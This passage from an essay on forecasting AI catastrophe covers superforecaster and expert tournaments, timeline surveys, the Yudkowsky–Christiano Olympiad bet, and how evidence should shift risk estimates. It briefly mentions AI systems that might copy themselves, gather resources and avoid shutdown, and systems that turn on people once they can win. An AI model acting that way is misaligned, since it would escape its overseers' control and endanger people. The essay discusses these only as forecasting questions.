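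Cappelen and colleagues also raise the number by asking whether humanity survives for a few thousand years. An oversight system with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 10% chance of failing within a century, but an 86% chance of failing within two thousand years. Their definition of destruction lowers the number a little. It includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI systems rule and leave people free in their private lives.

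### What months of argument changed

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether people who disagree about the inputs would agree more after talking them through. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on various dangers. They wrote forecasts, argued in teams for months, and earned rewards for persuasive reasoning. By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

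The institute followed up with a study of 22 people, published in 2024. Half were worried about AI and half were sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and interviews, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

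Each side could describe the other's position, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. They worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between them, roughly twenty percentage points, by only about one point.

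The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severely bad effects, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to become powerful, and they wanted stronger evidence before predicting that the world would change in an unusual way.

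That makes their forecasts of progress important, and these have not held up well. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's survey of April and May 2026, in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives before 2100. On this question, at least, the superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts.

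The panel's forecasts are also easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched events. An expert could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording in its report.

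### Bets and past predictions

In early 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano tested their views of AI progress with a bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expects gradual progress, gave it an 8% chance, while Yudkowsky, who expects sudden jumps, gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a system had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

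Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone evenly split between their views should have moved to 67% confidence in Yudkowsky's. He deserves credit for this, but he had also thought the result unlikely. The participants in the 2022 tournament did worse than he did, with the experts giving it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

Yudkowsky's record on timing is mixed. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving and expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. In 2001 he thought his own institute might build an AI able to surpass humans by around 2010. Garfinkel cited both predictions in arguing against deferring to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has also underestimated the technology that AI companies use. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected systems of its kind to become.

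Some sceptics have made worse predictions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Language models were soon answering such questions easily. LeCun might still be right that these models lack something essential, but his example was a poor test of that claim.

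### Predicting AI and predicting catastrophe

None of these predictions was about whether powerful AI would be misaligned. The chance of catastrophe depends on two judgements:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

The Olympiad result is evidence about whether powerful AI will arrive, but it is very little evidence about whether that AI would cause a catastrophe, since an AI can win a gold medal whatever its goals are. A sceptic who gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving this century, and catastrophe a 1% chance if it does, puts the total risk at 0.2%. If the sceptic becomes certain that powerful AI will arrive because progress has been rapid, the total rises only to 1%. For a sceptic who had given catastrophe a 20% chance, it would rise from 4% to 20%. The sceptics' poor record on capabilities therefore undermines low estimates that relied on slow progress,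 but not those that relied on alignment being easy.

When most people were ignoring AI, the pessimists correctly predicted that it would become enormously important. That success supports their confidence less than they might like, because their other claim, that training will produce systems that turn on people once those systems can win, has had no comparable test.

Every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong, and many of them convinced people, which is a reason to be suspicious of convincing stories about the end of the world. But this track record could not have included a correct prediction, because nobody would have survived to record it. Forecasts of smaller disasters are a fairer comparison, and some have come true.

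In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, repeats the demand for claims that evidence could disprove. A forecast with a deadline meets that demand. If people are still here ten years after Soares's interview, that would count noticeably against his forecast, taken as 50%, but barely against one of 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range. Someone who was evenly split between Soares's forecast and a rival forecast of 1% should then be 66% confident in the rival. If they had been split between 10% and 1%, they should be only 52% confident in the rival.
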